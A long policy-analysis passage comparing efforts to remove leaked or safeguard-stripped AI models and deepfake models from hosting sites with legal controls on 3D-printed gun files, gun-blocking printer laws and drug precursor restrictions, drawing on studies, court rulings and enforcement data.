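A larger removal took place in May 2025, when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors and new regulations. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how users organised to archive more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face. 404 Media noted in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that Hugging Face's content policy at the time did not explicitly forbid models that recreate a real person's likeness.

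Measured by the number of models, this displacement was probably far from complete. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had identified almost 35,000 deepfake models, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. If the two counts are roughly comparable, the rescue effort saved about one model in seven. Volunteers probably saved the most popular ones first, so the share of use that survived could be far higher. Neither source gives downloads before and after the move, which would show how much use survived.

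In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a message board where people request and share fake sexual images. They collected working links to 1,451 models described as sexual, and 98.7% of the models were available through a single archive of files that other sites had removed. Hugging Face or Civitai had originally hosted nearly all of the archived models, and 63.0% had disappeared from their first host at least once.

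The 63.0% is the share of still-downloadable models that had once been deleted, not the share of deleted models that survive. Cui and colleagues sampled only models that people could still download, so their sample excludes any that disappeared for good. Their figures show that removed models often remain available to people who know about the archive, but not how often removal works. The archive is a single point of failure. The researchers withheld its name to avoid sending it visitors, and nobody has yet reported what happens when such an archive closes.

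Some evidence suggests that convenience matters even when copies survive. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub built to use modified models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Developers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the surge in new modified models, and coincided with the growth of a registry that lets developers install a model with one command. One model family available there by default powered 30% of the applications.

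Other things changed in 2025 too, including how easily people could write software with AI, so the registry may have mattered less than 10a Labs thinks. But if 10a Labs is right, keeping a leaked model out of the convenient registries would reduce the number of tools built on it, even if the file were still available by torrent.

### Recognising a copied model

A host that wants to keep a model off its site has to recognise the model when somebody uploads it again. The least computationally demanding way is to compare the file's hash, a short code derived from the whole file, with the hashes of banned files. Two different files almost never share a hash, so false alarms are not a concern. But changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash. All 8,164 repackaged copies would get past a check against the hashes of their originals, although the people who made them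 were not trying to hide anything.

Hosts can also rely on what uploaders disclose. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) built family trees for 1.86 million models from information on Hugging Face about how they were related. 10a Labs could identify the origin of all but 6.3% of the repositories it found. Uploaders name the original model because users search for it, and they would be more careful if naming it led to removal. Searching for coded terms works badly. *Video Deepfake Abuse* found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched terms often associated with abusive images, but the terms included "realistic" and "girl", which also describe many innocent models.

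Comparing the weights themselves is harder to defeat. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, while a modified model stays close to the one it came from. A simple measure of closeness multiplies the matching weights *a* and *b* of two models and scales the result:

similarity = Σ*ab* ÷ √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

Identical weights score 1. In an idealised case, unrelated weights score close to 0, and with 16.8 million weights the score would typically differ from 0 by only about 0.0002. If changes to a copy amount to 10% of the size of the original weights and point in a random direction, the copy still scores 1 ÷ √1.01, or about 0.995. A copy is therefore still easy to recognise after ordinary modification and quantisation.

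Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, tested more careful versions of this idea on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. An uploader who knows the test can disguise a copy without changing how it behaves. The researchers therefore also developed a version that resists such disguises, but it lacks the same mathematical guarantee about false alarms.

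Other tests need only a model's answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) detected 80–90% of derived models in collections totalling more than 600 models, and 90–95% of the models they flagged were derived. The share of correct flags would be much lower on a site where copies are rare. Suppose that 500 of Hugging Face's 2.67 million repositories contain a leaked model, and that a test catches 85% of them but also flags one unrelated model in a thousand. It would find 425 copies and raise about 2,670 false alarms, so six out of seven flags would be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, there would be about three false alarms.

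These methods suit leaked weights better than modified open-weight models. Weight comparison can link a model to GLM-5.3, but it cannot distinguish a version altered for attacks from one altered to summarise medical notes. Every derivative of a leaked model is unauthorised, so ancestry alone justifies removing it. To make the comparison, the host needs either a summary of the weights from the developer or a leaked copy. The comparison does not work on LoRAs, because they contain only changes to a model's weights, but they are useless without the underlying model.

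### Legal grounds for a removal demand

A host can remove almost anything under its own terms of service. The law matters when the host refuses, or when an uploader objects.

Copyright is the usual tool, and Meta used it against the LLaMA download scripts. American law protects a host from liability if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. The uploader can object, and the host may then restore the file unless the claimant goes to court. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, think it unlikely, because copyright requires a human author and a training process produces the weights. A notice can still work as long as nobody contests it, and someone who has uploaded stolen weights has good reason not to, since doing so could mean giving a court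 their name.

Trade secret law fits a theft better. A developer can sue the thief and anyone who knowingly passes the secret on, and in extraordinary cases a US court can order a seizure to stop the secret from spreading. But the claim weakens as the weights spread, because widely available weights are hard to call secret. In 2004 a California appeals court threw out an injunction against a man who had republished a DVD-decryption program, partly because hundreds of websites had already posted it. If weights spread as fast as LLaMA's did, the developer's claim would be at its strongest for only hours or days.

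Contracts bind the people who agreed to them, and while Meta's approved researchers had accepted a licence, the strangers who downloaded the torrent had not. Open-weight developers have a related problem with acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden uses. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found such policies for only 21.2%, while 61.4% used permissive licences that leave little room for restrictions. They add that American courts tend to doubt that terms are binding when users could reach them only through a link and never accepted them.

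Licensing is becoming somewhat more restrictive. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that licences with use policies are displacing fully open ones, as measured by downloads. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that Z.ai did not use the permissive MIT licence for GLM-5.3. Even if a use policy is valid, the developer still has to find out who is breaking it.

Export law briefly offered another option. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with the most computing power. It exempted weights that their developers had published. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In any case, the rule was better suited to stopping a company from sending weights abroad than to removing them from a public site.

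Hosts have the least room to dispute a removal demand when it rests on criminal law, but criminal law covers only particular kinds of model. In February 2025 the UK government proposed making it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Transformer reported in June 2026 that the UK had passed legislation against distributing tools for non-consensual sexual images but had not yet implemented it. Offences of this kind depend on a tool's purpose. They could cover a LoRA made to undress a particular woman, but probably not a leaked general-purpose model that can write software and essays as well as malicious code.

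A developer's best chance of getting a leaked model removed is to send a copyright notice and assert trade secrecy on the first day, to a host that would rather not keep the file. Large commercial hosts would probably comply, but someone would have to take an archive built to preserve removed files to court in the country where it operates, because it would not comply with a notice.

### Whether modified models should stay available

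Security researchers have legitimate uses for models that do not refuse. They may need to write an attack to test a defence, and strict safeguards can't distinguish their requests from a criminal's. Hugging Face itself had this problem during the July 2026 break-in. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the safeguards on American models hindered the company's defenders. Hugging Face instead analysed the attack with GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and stolen credentials inside the company.

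That episode supports having capable open-weight models, but it is weaker evidence for modified ones, since nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that anyone had altered its copy of GLM 5.2. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that the developer of one modification tool says most demand comes from legitimate research. He has an interest in saying so, and the download counts can't confirm it. 10a Labs classified three-quarters of the applications it found as ambiguous, so its findings don't settle the question either.

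Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that professionals find these models useful for investigating vulnerabilities. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished product to everybody is a different matter. This seems right, since taking models off hosting sites, like blocking pirate sites, is most likely to deter casual users. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, goes further and argues that the benefits do not outweigh the risks.

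Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, wants a middle ground between models that developers control completely and models with almost no limits. A host could move toward this by verifying who downloads a modified model, instead of either deleting it or leaving it open to everyone. Researchers would lose some privacy and a little time, but people looking for a quick way to write ransomware would have to identify themselves or go elsewhere.

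Hugging Face already lets uploaders choose whether to set conditions on access. Sokhansanj points out that people who re-upload a model often drop the login that its original developer required, which makes downloads harder to trace. Access checks would therefore have to cover the repackaged copies, and it would be sensible to start with the few accounts that publish most of them.

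## Banning files and blocking printers: 3D-printed firearms

A 3D printer builds solid objects, usually from plastic, by following a digital design, and some of these designs are for guns. Like leaked model weights, gun designs are easy to copy and do nothing until someone runs them on a machine. Some American states have made it an offence to share them, which goes further than removing them, as hosts do with unwanted models. New York and California have also passed laws aimed at the printers.

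### The Liberator and its copies

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by law student Cody Wilson, published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The US State Department then asked the group to take the files down, saying that posting them online might break arms export rules. The group complied, but others had already posted copies on The Pirate Bay.

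Most of the downloaders can't have printed the gun. *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) cites an industry association's estimate that the world had about 30,000 3D printers in 2012, fewer than a third of the number of downloads. Many people probably downloaded the files out of curiosity or in protest, but any of them could later pass a copy to someone with a printer. Curious downloaders of a leaked model could keep it in circulation in the same way.

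Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015 and failed to get an early order lifting the ban. In 2018 the government agreed in a settlement to let the company publish. The files went back online in late July. Several states sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle suspended the permission. Within hours, gun-rights groups that were not parties to the case had put copies on mirror sites.

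The dispute then moved to the states, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. New Jersey's attorney general had ordered the company to stop publishing files for the state's residents, and in November 2018 the legislature made it a crime to send them to anyone in New Jersey who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company responded by taking the files off its website from August to November 2018 and mailing them to customers on USB drives and memory cards, according to *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the appeals court's opinion in the company's challenge to that law. It resumed online publication in 2020, but it now screens visitors and refuses people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence and everyone outside the United States.

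The New Jersey law therefore changed how the best-known publisher behaves, but probably did little to limit what the state's residents can find. The forensic scientist Stefan Schaufelbühl and colleagues examined more than 2,100 designs for printed firearms on websites that anyone can visit with an ordinary browser. That count does not measure how many of the designs work or how many people have printed them, but someone Defense Distributed turns away has plenty of other sources.

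Some hosts have also removed gun designs. Thingiverse, a large library of free designs for 3D printers, did so in 2025 under pressure from Manhattan's district attorney. The designs remain on sites run by gun enthusiasts, so here too removal mainly deters casual users. Those users may include children, since some as young as 14 have made printed guns, according to Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026).

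Defense Distributed has a name, an address and customers, so a state can threaten it with prosecution. Someone who posts leaked weights is more likely to be anonymous, and may already have broken the law to get them.

### Gun files and the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts first decide whether it covers an activity. If it does, they weigh the government's reasons for restricting the activity. Defense Distributed argued that the amendment covers all computer code. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously rejected that argument.

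Krause, who wrote the opinion, held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Anyone claiming protection has to show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. A court should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

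Another appeals court had earlier compared code to a musical score, which musicians use to communicate even though most people cannot read it. Krause replied that a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine do something without conveying an idea to anyone. She added that code does not qualify for free-speech protection just because it could teach someone something. Using an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she noted that robbing a bank can teach people how to rob banks, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it. She thought code was more like navigation charts, which courts have treated as technical tools even though they convey information.

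The court did not decide whether gun designs are functional or expressive, because the company's complaint did not contain enough information. The company did not identify which of its files the New Jersey law banned. Some of its files were text about gun laws, which the statute does not restrict, and others "concerning" the Liberator might have been about the pistol's history. The company also asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but did not explain what the printable ones communicated or to whom. The trial judge had invited the company to add these details, and it declined.

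Two other challenges to the law also failed. The company argued that the law was too vague, because a file that "may be used" to print a gun might be useful to one programmer and useless to another. The court disagreed because the law covers only a narrow class of digital designs, and the test is whether they can program a printer to make a gun or a gun part. The claim based on the right to bear arms failed because nobody in the case alleged that the law had stopped them from printing a gun.

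The ruling does not decide whether the First Amendment covers printable design files or, if it does, whether New Jersey has good enough reasons to restrict them. Everytown Law, whose parent organisation campaigns for gun control and supported New Jersey in the case, goes further than the court did by reading the decision as confirming that states can restrict these files. Wilson told Courthouse News that the judges had purposefully evaded the question (*Third Circuit backs New Jersey’s crackdown on 3D-printed gun code*, 2026). But the court had set out what it needed to know, and a plaintiff who described the files more fully could still bring a stronger case.

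Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) judged that the ruling improves technology companies' chances of winning protection for code, provided that courts find the code expressive. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about whether code that communicates something is covered without further proof. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, with no decision by 2 December.

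### Would the same reasoning apply to model weights?

The Third Circuit was considering gun files, so applying its factors to model weights is inference. On most of those factors, weights look more functional than a gun design. An engineer can open a design and see the shape of a part, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Most people download weights to run them on a computer. Someone who posted a leaked model with instructions for running it would have trouble arguing that the file itself expressed an idea.

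Researchers would have a better argument, because some of them study weights to understand how a model works and publish their findings for others to check. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel found encryption code expressive for similar reasons, relying on evidence that cryptographers used it to state and test ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion. The panel had also expressed no view on code that only machines read, which is closer to what weights are.

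An activist who published stolen weights in protest might claim that publishing them was expressive. Krause quotes the Supreme Court's long-standing rejection of the idea that conduct becomes speech whenever the person intends to express something by it. But her own test includes intent, so a judge applying it could still take the protest seriously.

People who repost a leaked model but had no part in stealing it might also rely on *Bartnicki v. Vopper*. In that 2001 case, the Supreme Court protected people who disclosed a phone call between union negotiators that an unknown person had illegally recorded. Krause's reading makes this argument harder, because she stresses that the recording was itself a conversation about a public issue. A leaked memo about a model's dangers would fit that description much better than the model's weights.

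Even if the First Amendment covers weights, a government could restrict them for good enough reasons. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that the DVD-decryption program discussed earlier was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program made a computer do. The same argument could support a ban on leaked weights.

Such a ban could be harder to draft than to defend. New Jersey's law specifies a type of file and a single function, but a capable general-purpose model can do thousands of things. A ban on weights that "may be used" to write malware would cover almost every good open-weight model. As with removals by hosts, it would be simpler to go by the file's origin and ban knowingly distributing weights that the developer never released.

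New York restricts possession of gun-making code as well as its distribution. *Regulation of Convertible Pistols and Pistol Converters (the “Glock Ban”)*, a bulletin for police chiefs, explains that a 2026 law makes it a misdemeanour to possess such code with intent to make a prohibited item illegally. A similar offence for leaked weights would not criminalise people who download them out of curiosity, and would let police act before an attack. But prosecutors would have to prove what someone meant to do with a file that has many innocent uses.

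### Printers that refuse to print guns

The same New York law also applies to the printers themselves. *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a printer to check each design before it starts and refuse any that would produce a gun or certain parts, including unfinished frames and receivers, which house a gun's firing mechanism. Its definition of a printer also covers computer-controlled machines that cut an object out of a block of material.

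California's governor signed a similar bill, AB 2047, on 26 September. The successive versions reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that legislators weakened it considerably. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analysed in June would have had the state list approved printers and ban the sale of others. That summer's drafts set a date of December 2029 for the sales ban and made it a crime to disable the blocking technology in order to make guns. The final law omits both, and it has no effect unless ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards, publishes a standard for the technology.

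| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| What printers must refuse | Guns, unfinished frames and receivers, other major parts, and devices that convert a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun | Guns and devices that convert a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun |
| What happens first | A group of experts recommends standards within a year of convening | From July 2027 at the latest, the state checks every quarter for an ASTM standard |
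| Time to write the rules | Nine months from the recommendations | 24 months after the state finds that ASTM has published |
| When the sales ban begins | One year after the rules | One year after the rules or guidance |
| What could stop it | The experts find that the technology is not feasible | ASTM publishes nothing by July 2029, or its standard does not show that the technology is feasible |
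| Who or what is exempt | Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, after the attorney general approves | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry |

New York's deadlines add up to about three years, so its ban could begin in mid-2029 if the experts approve the technology. California's ban would begin in mid-2030 if ASTM published a standard in time for a check in July 2027 and the state took its full 24 months. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, expects ASTM never to publish a standard, because he thinks reliable detection is impossible. He opposes the law, but he is right that it may never take effect.

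People in both states who already own a printer can keep using it. California's statute has no exemption for existing machines, although the headline of Morales (2026), *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, describes them as exempt. The statute regulates sales and paid transfers and does not distinguish between new and used machines. Once the ban begins, an owner who sells an old printer without blocking technology would therefore seem to break the law. New York's ban, in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), also applies to anyone who sells or delivers a printer. Members of the gun industry who violate it face a penalty of $5,000 per machine.

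### How the blocking would work, and the objections

The software would compare the shape of each object with a library of known gun parts and reject anything too similar. An earlier version of California's bill described two ways to make the check hard to skip. Manufacturers could build it into the printer's own software, or make the printer accept instructions only from one approved program, which would check the design first. The second method would prevent people from using other software for ordinary printing.

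New York may create the library itself, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer makers and researchers. The state would then hold an unusually complete collection of the files it is trying to keep from spreading, so the law requires safeguards against unauthorised access. California has a similar problem, because 3D-printing companies need gun files to test their software. The state already has a law against distributing these files, but AB 2047 protects people who share them solely for such testing.

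An employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching technology and would benefit if the laws took effect, told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready for this use. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing thinks the blocking won't work, although his association supports both states' legislation. He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere. Stevenson points out that a hand drill looks somewhat like a gun. If the software lets drills through, gun designers can make their weapons look like drills.

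These objections are persuasive about determined gunmakers, but blocking may still stop casual ones. Software should be able to recognise an unaltered copy of a well-known design, which is what a teenager with a new printer is most likely to try. It would have much more trouble with a part that someone had reshaped or split into pieces. An altered AI model is easier to recognise than an altered gun part, because its weights usually stay close to the original's.

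A stricter filter catches more disguised parts but also blocks more harmless objects. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Lieb that pipes might resemble gun parts and an S-shaped wall hanger a device for converting a gun to automatic fire. If a million printers each ran 100 jobs a year and the filter wrongly blocked one job in 10,000, it would stop 10,000 harmless jobs a year. Mir also points out that if the printer sends designs to an online service for checking, inventors and artists lose some control over unpublished work.

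Some of the legal categories are unsettled too. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled two federal provisions on unfinished gun parts unconstitutional, partly because terms such as "readily" convertible were too vague. The ruling does not directly affect New York's printer law, but Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means*, observes that printer makers may have to write software that draws distinctions the courts are still arguing about. Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, asks whether the law should treat a blueprint's code as speech or as a component of a gun, a question the Third Circuit left unanswered.

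Even a perfect filter would take years to have much effect, because it applies only to machines sold after the ban begins. Decker estimates that the world now has more than three million 3D printers. If owners replaced a fifth of them every year, half would still lack the filter two and a half years into a ban, and someone planning to make a gun could keep an old one. Controls built into AI chips would also take effect slowly, for the same reason.

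### Gun kits and what police recover

"Ghost guns" are homemade guns without serial numbers. Before printing became common, people usually built them from kits containing an unfinished frame and the other parts. Sellers treated the unfinished frame as an ordinary piece of plastic, so buyers did not need a background check. The best-known seller was Polymer80, a Nevada company.

In August 2022 the federal government began treating many of these kits as firearms, which required serial numbers, background checks and sales records. Los Angeles and Baltimore sued Polymer80 and won settlements that restricted its sales. The company closed in 2024, and in 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal law covers at least some kits. Unlike a design file, a kit is a physical product that someone has to manufacture, store, sell and ship.

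Police figures are the best available evidence of what happened next, though they count only the guns that officers find and recognise. According to Lieb, police reported about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to the federal government in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023. These national figures are inconclusive because some of the increase may reflect better reporting, they do not separate kits from printed guns, and they stop a year before Polymer80 closed.

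*Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) reports that California police recovered 17% fewer ghost guns from crimes in 2025 than in 2024, and 37% fewer than in 2021. Recoveries therefore fell by about 24% between 2021 and 2024, so the decline was faster in the year after Polymer80 closed than in the years before.

Recoveries of printed guns, by contrast, rose from 32 in 2020 to 325 in 2024 across 20 US cities, according to the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety. The Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation* (2026) presents these figures as the reason for AB 2047. Although recoveries increased tenfold, the 2024 total averages about 16 guns per city. Police may also have become better at recognising printed guns.

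Some people who would once have bought a kit have probably turned to printing. But California's total includes printed guns, so the 37% decline already accounts for any switch from kits to printers. It does not account for people who bought an ordinary gun illegally instead. According to the same state figures, 42% of the guns that California police recovered and traced in 2025 originally came from dealers in other states.

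The decline in ghost guns may also have little to do with kits. Firearm homicides in California fell by 19% in 2025, slightly more than ghost gun recoveries did. If there was less gun crime, police would have found fewer guns of every kind. Even if regulation caused some of the decline, the effect of the federal rule is hard to isolate because California passed its own restrictions on unfinished parts in 2022. A better test would compare ghost guns as a share of all recovered guns in states with and without their own restrictions.

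It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that controlling kits worked better than controlling files. Printed guns became more common while several states had laws against sharing the files, and ghost guns as a whole became less common after governments restricted kits. This is not a fair test of file bans, because printers also became much cheaper and better during those years, and printed guns might have increased even faster without the bans. But if kit regulation caused even a third of California's decline since 2021, it was still reducing recoveries by about 12% some three years after the 2022 rules. None of the piracy studies followed their users for that long.

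That reduction could shrink again. The Texas ruling prevents federal officials from enforcing the two provisions against Defense Distributed, which now sells unfinished frames and its own build kit. State restrictions still apply to those products, so comparing states with and without such restrictions could soon show how much effect the federal rule had.

Controls on kits also have a practical advantage over controls on files or printers. Someone who builds ten guns from kits needs ten frames, and a regulator has a chance to interrupt each purchase. The same person needs to download a design only once, and one printer can make all ten frames. A computer that runs a leaked model is like the printer in that its owner can keep using it after new sales stop.

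## Restricting scarce inputs: what drug precursor controls show

Nobody can recall a drug recipe once it is in circulation, but anyone who follows it needs ingredients. Some of these ingredients, called precursors, come from a small number of lawful manufacturers. Governments can license those companies, make them record their customers, require a permit for each export or ban sales. Drug producers use up precursors with every batch, so they have to keep buying more. Most precursors also have lawful uses, so regulators usually try to keep them away from drug producers without shutting down the lawful trade.

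Researchers can't count illegal sales, so they look for signs of a shortage. Prices may rise, and purity may fall because dealers often dilute a scarce drug instead of charging more for it, as Petrova (2026) explains in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*. If the shortage is serious, fewer users should need hospital treatment and fewer arrestees should test positive. Each of these measures can mislead, so a result is more convincing when several change together.

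### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In mid-1995, as methamphetamine use was growing among Americans, the US government disrupted the supply of the drug's precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for addiction treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

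People under arrest are more likely than most to be heavy users with regular dealers, so this shortage seems to have affected committed users as well as casual ones. Blocking websites and removing files, by contrast, mainly deter casual users.

The effect was large but temporary. Prices returned to their original level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests came close to their earlier levels within 18 months. If the 50% drop in hospital admissions shrank steadily to nothing over those 18 months, it prevented as many admissions as stopping them all for 4.5 months would have (0.5 × 18 ÷ 2). By the same measure, closing the German piracy site kino.to was equivalent to stopping all illegal viewing for about 1.3 weeks. Felony arrests for methamphetamine fell by half, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

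Several years earlier, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) had questioned similar findings by Cunningham and Liu, who credited federal precursor rules introduced in 1989, 1995 and 1997 with sharp reductions in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in western states. Reuter and Caulkins compared those results with other measures and found mixed support. The estimated number of new users did not fall after any of the three rules. In 1989 emergency-room visits involving methamphetamine fell by 40%, but visits involving other drugs also fell, by 25%. The American and Colombian governments were attacking the cocaine trade at the time, so the precursor rule may explain only part of the drop in methamphetamine visits.

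The 1995 result is better supported. Emergency visits involving methamphetamine fell by 31%, while visits involving other drugs rose by 6%. In San Diego, the share of male arrestees who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. However, the price figures that Reuter and Caulkins used showed no increase in 1995. A spike lasting less than four months is easier to miss in quarterly figures, but a tripling of the price should still have been visible, so I trust the fall in hospital admissions more than the rise in price.

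Reuter and Caulkins also objected that Cunningham and Liu had estimated the peak size of each effect, whereas the benefit depends on the total effect over time. Cunningham and Liu themselves reported that the effects had almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months.

### Restrictions on cold medicines

Methamphetamine producers adapted partly by finding precursors that the rules did not yet cover. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes this happening after each of four federal laws. The 1988 law regulated bulk chemicals but not finished medicines, and the later laws exempted some products or types of packaging. By the early 2000s, many small American laboratories relied on cold medicines from shops.

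Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy. Shops had to keep them behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most states required buyers to show identification, and 24 made shops keep a log of purchases. Federal restrictions extended similar rules nationwide in 2006.

Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare those that already had restrictions with those that did not, while allowing for each state's existing trend. This design is stronger than comparing the whole country before and after 1995, since a nationwide change in the drug market would affect both groups of states.

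Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. The laws affected small laboratories most, so domestic output fell by less, about 25%. The quality-adjusted price of methamphetamine did not rise. Neither positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients nor drug arrests changed significantly. They conclude that users found methamphetamine made elsewhere, which fits reports from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that imports from Mexico increased around the same time.

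Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2014), in *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs*, compared Mississippi with a weighted average of other places, mainly Kentucky, Tennessee and Washington, DC, chosen to resemble it before the law. Over the next two years police seized 1,209 small laboratories in Mississippi, 65% fewer than the 3,500 in the weighted average. They repeated the calculation for 48 other states and Washington, DC, and none showed as large a fall.

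Cunningham and colleagues again found no effect on the drug's price. They had no direct data on drug use. The number of seizures also depends on how hard the police look, so if officers in Mississippi searched less after the law passed, the number of laboratories fell by less than 65%.

Imports can explain why closing so many laboratories made little difference to users. Cunningham and colleagues note that about 80% of the methamphetamine Americans consumed came from Mexico. If domestic laboratories supplied the other 20%, a 25% cut in their output would reduce total supply by only 5%, even if nobody replaced the lost output. The studies would have had trouble detecting such a small change.

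Closing small laboratories still has some value, because they cause fires, injuries and pollution. But Cunningham and colleagues cite national estimates for 2005 of $29 million for clean-up and $32 million for injuries and deaths, which together are less than 0.3% of methamphetamine's total social cost of $23 billion.

Results from the Czech Republic are also discouraging. The country, which had 264 of the 300 methamphetamine laboratories reported in the EU in 2017, began tightening its rules on cold medicines in 2009. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, examined monthly data from 2004 to 2016. Because the government introduced the restrictions gradually, they used statistical tests that look for abrupt changes without assuming a date. They found no fall in methamphetamine arrests or in hospital admissions for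 methamphetamine poisoning.

Producers who had bought medicines from Czech pharmacies began getting them from neighbouring countries. Organised groups and foreign nationals became more involved in a market that small "kitchen" laboratories had dominated. Petruželka and Barták think the restrictions plausibly caused this shift, because larger groups were better able to get round them. They cite a Canadian study that offered a similar explanation for a rise in hospital admissions after some precursor controls.

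The Czech evidence has two important weaknesses. Police data were missing for 2009, the year the tightening began, so the researchers estimated them. In 2013 the police made drug markets a priority, which probably increased arrests and may have hidden a modest benefit from the restrictions.

### The fentanyl shortage that began in 2023

US deaths from fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold over 15 years. They then fell by 34%, from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, according to final figures in Liu's testimony to Congress, *China’s Role in America’s Fentanyl Crisis* (2026). Teletica's *Por qué han disminuido tan drásticamente las muertes por sobredosis de fentanilo* (2026) points out that no major medical advance or national expansion of rehabilitation centres coincided with the drop.

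In January 2026 Vangelov and colleagues suggested in *Science* that producers had run short of fentanyl, possibly because of events in China. The co-authors included Reuter and Caulkins, who had been cautious about the methamphetamine rules.

Petrova describes several signs of a shortage. The average purity of seized fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 11% at the end of 2024. The number of seizures fell 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. The researchers also searched drug forums on Reddit for "drought" and related terms, and checked by hand that the posts were about fentanyl. Complaints jumped in July 2023 and became so common that moderators temporarily banned them. They surged again after the ban ended in mid-2024.

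Most American fentanyl arrives ready-made from Mexico, whereas Canadian traffickers largely import precursors and make their own. A fight between Mexican cartels or tighter security at the US–Mexico border should therefore have had little effect on Canada, but opioid deaths there also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. Canada has also relied more on public health measures, including centres where people can take drugs under supervision (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so a change in American drug policy is unlikely to explain the decline in both countries. Both markets do, however, depend on precursors from China.

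Chinese authorities removed online advertisements for precursors, shut down marketplaces and warned chemical companies not to sell to drug producers. The DEA's 2025 threat assessment, quoted in Dailyfly's *DEA Report Finds Fentanyl Purity Falling, But no Less Dangerous*, reported that many producers in Mexico had difficulty getting key precursors and that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling them.

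The timing makes it hard to credit these measures with the whole shortage. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate on drug enforcement in November 2023, about four months after the complaints on Reddit began, and the new Chinese controls that Liu lists took effect in September 2024 and July 2025. These steps came too late to have started the shortage, though they could have prolonged it. American prosecutors charged three Chinese chemical companies in June 2023, shortly before the complaints began, but nobody has shown that the charges made other suppliers more cautious.

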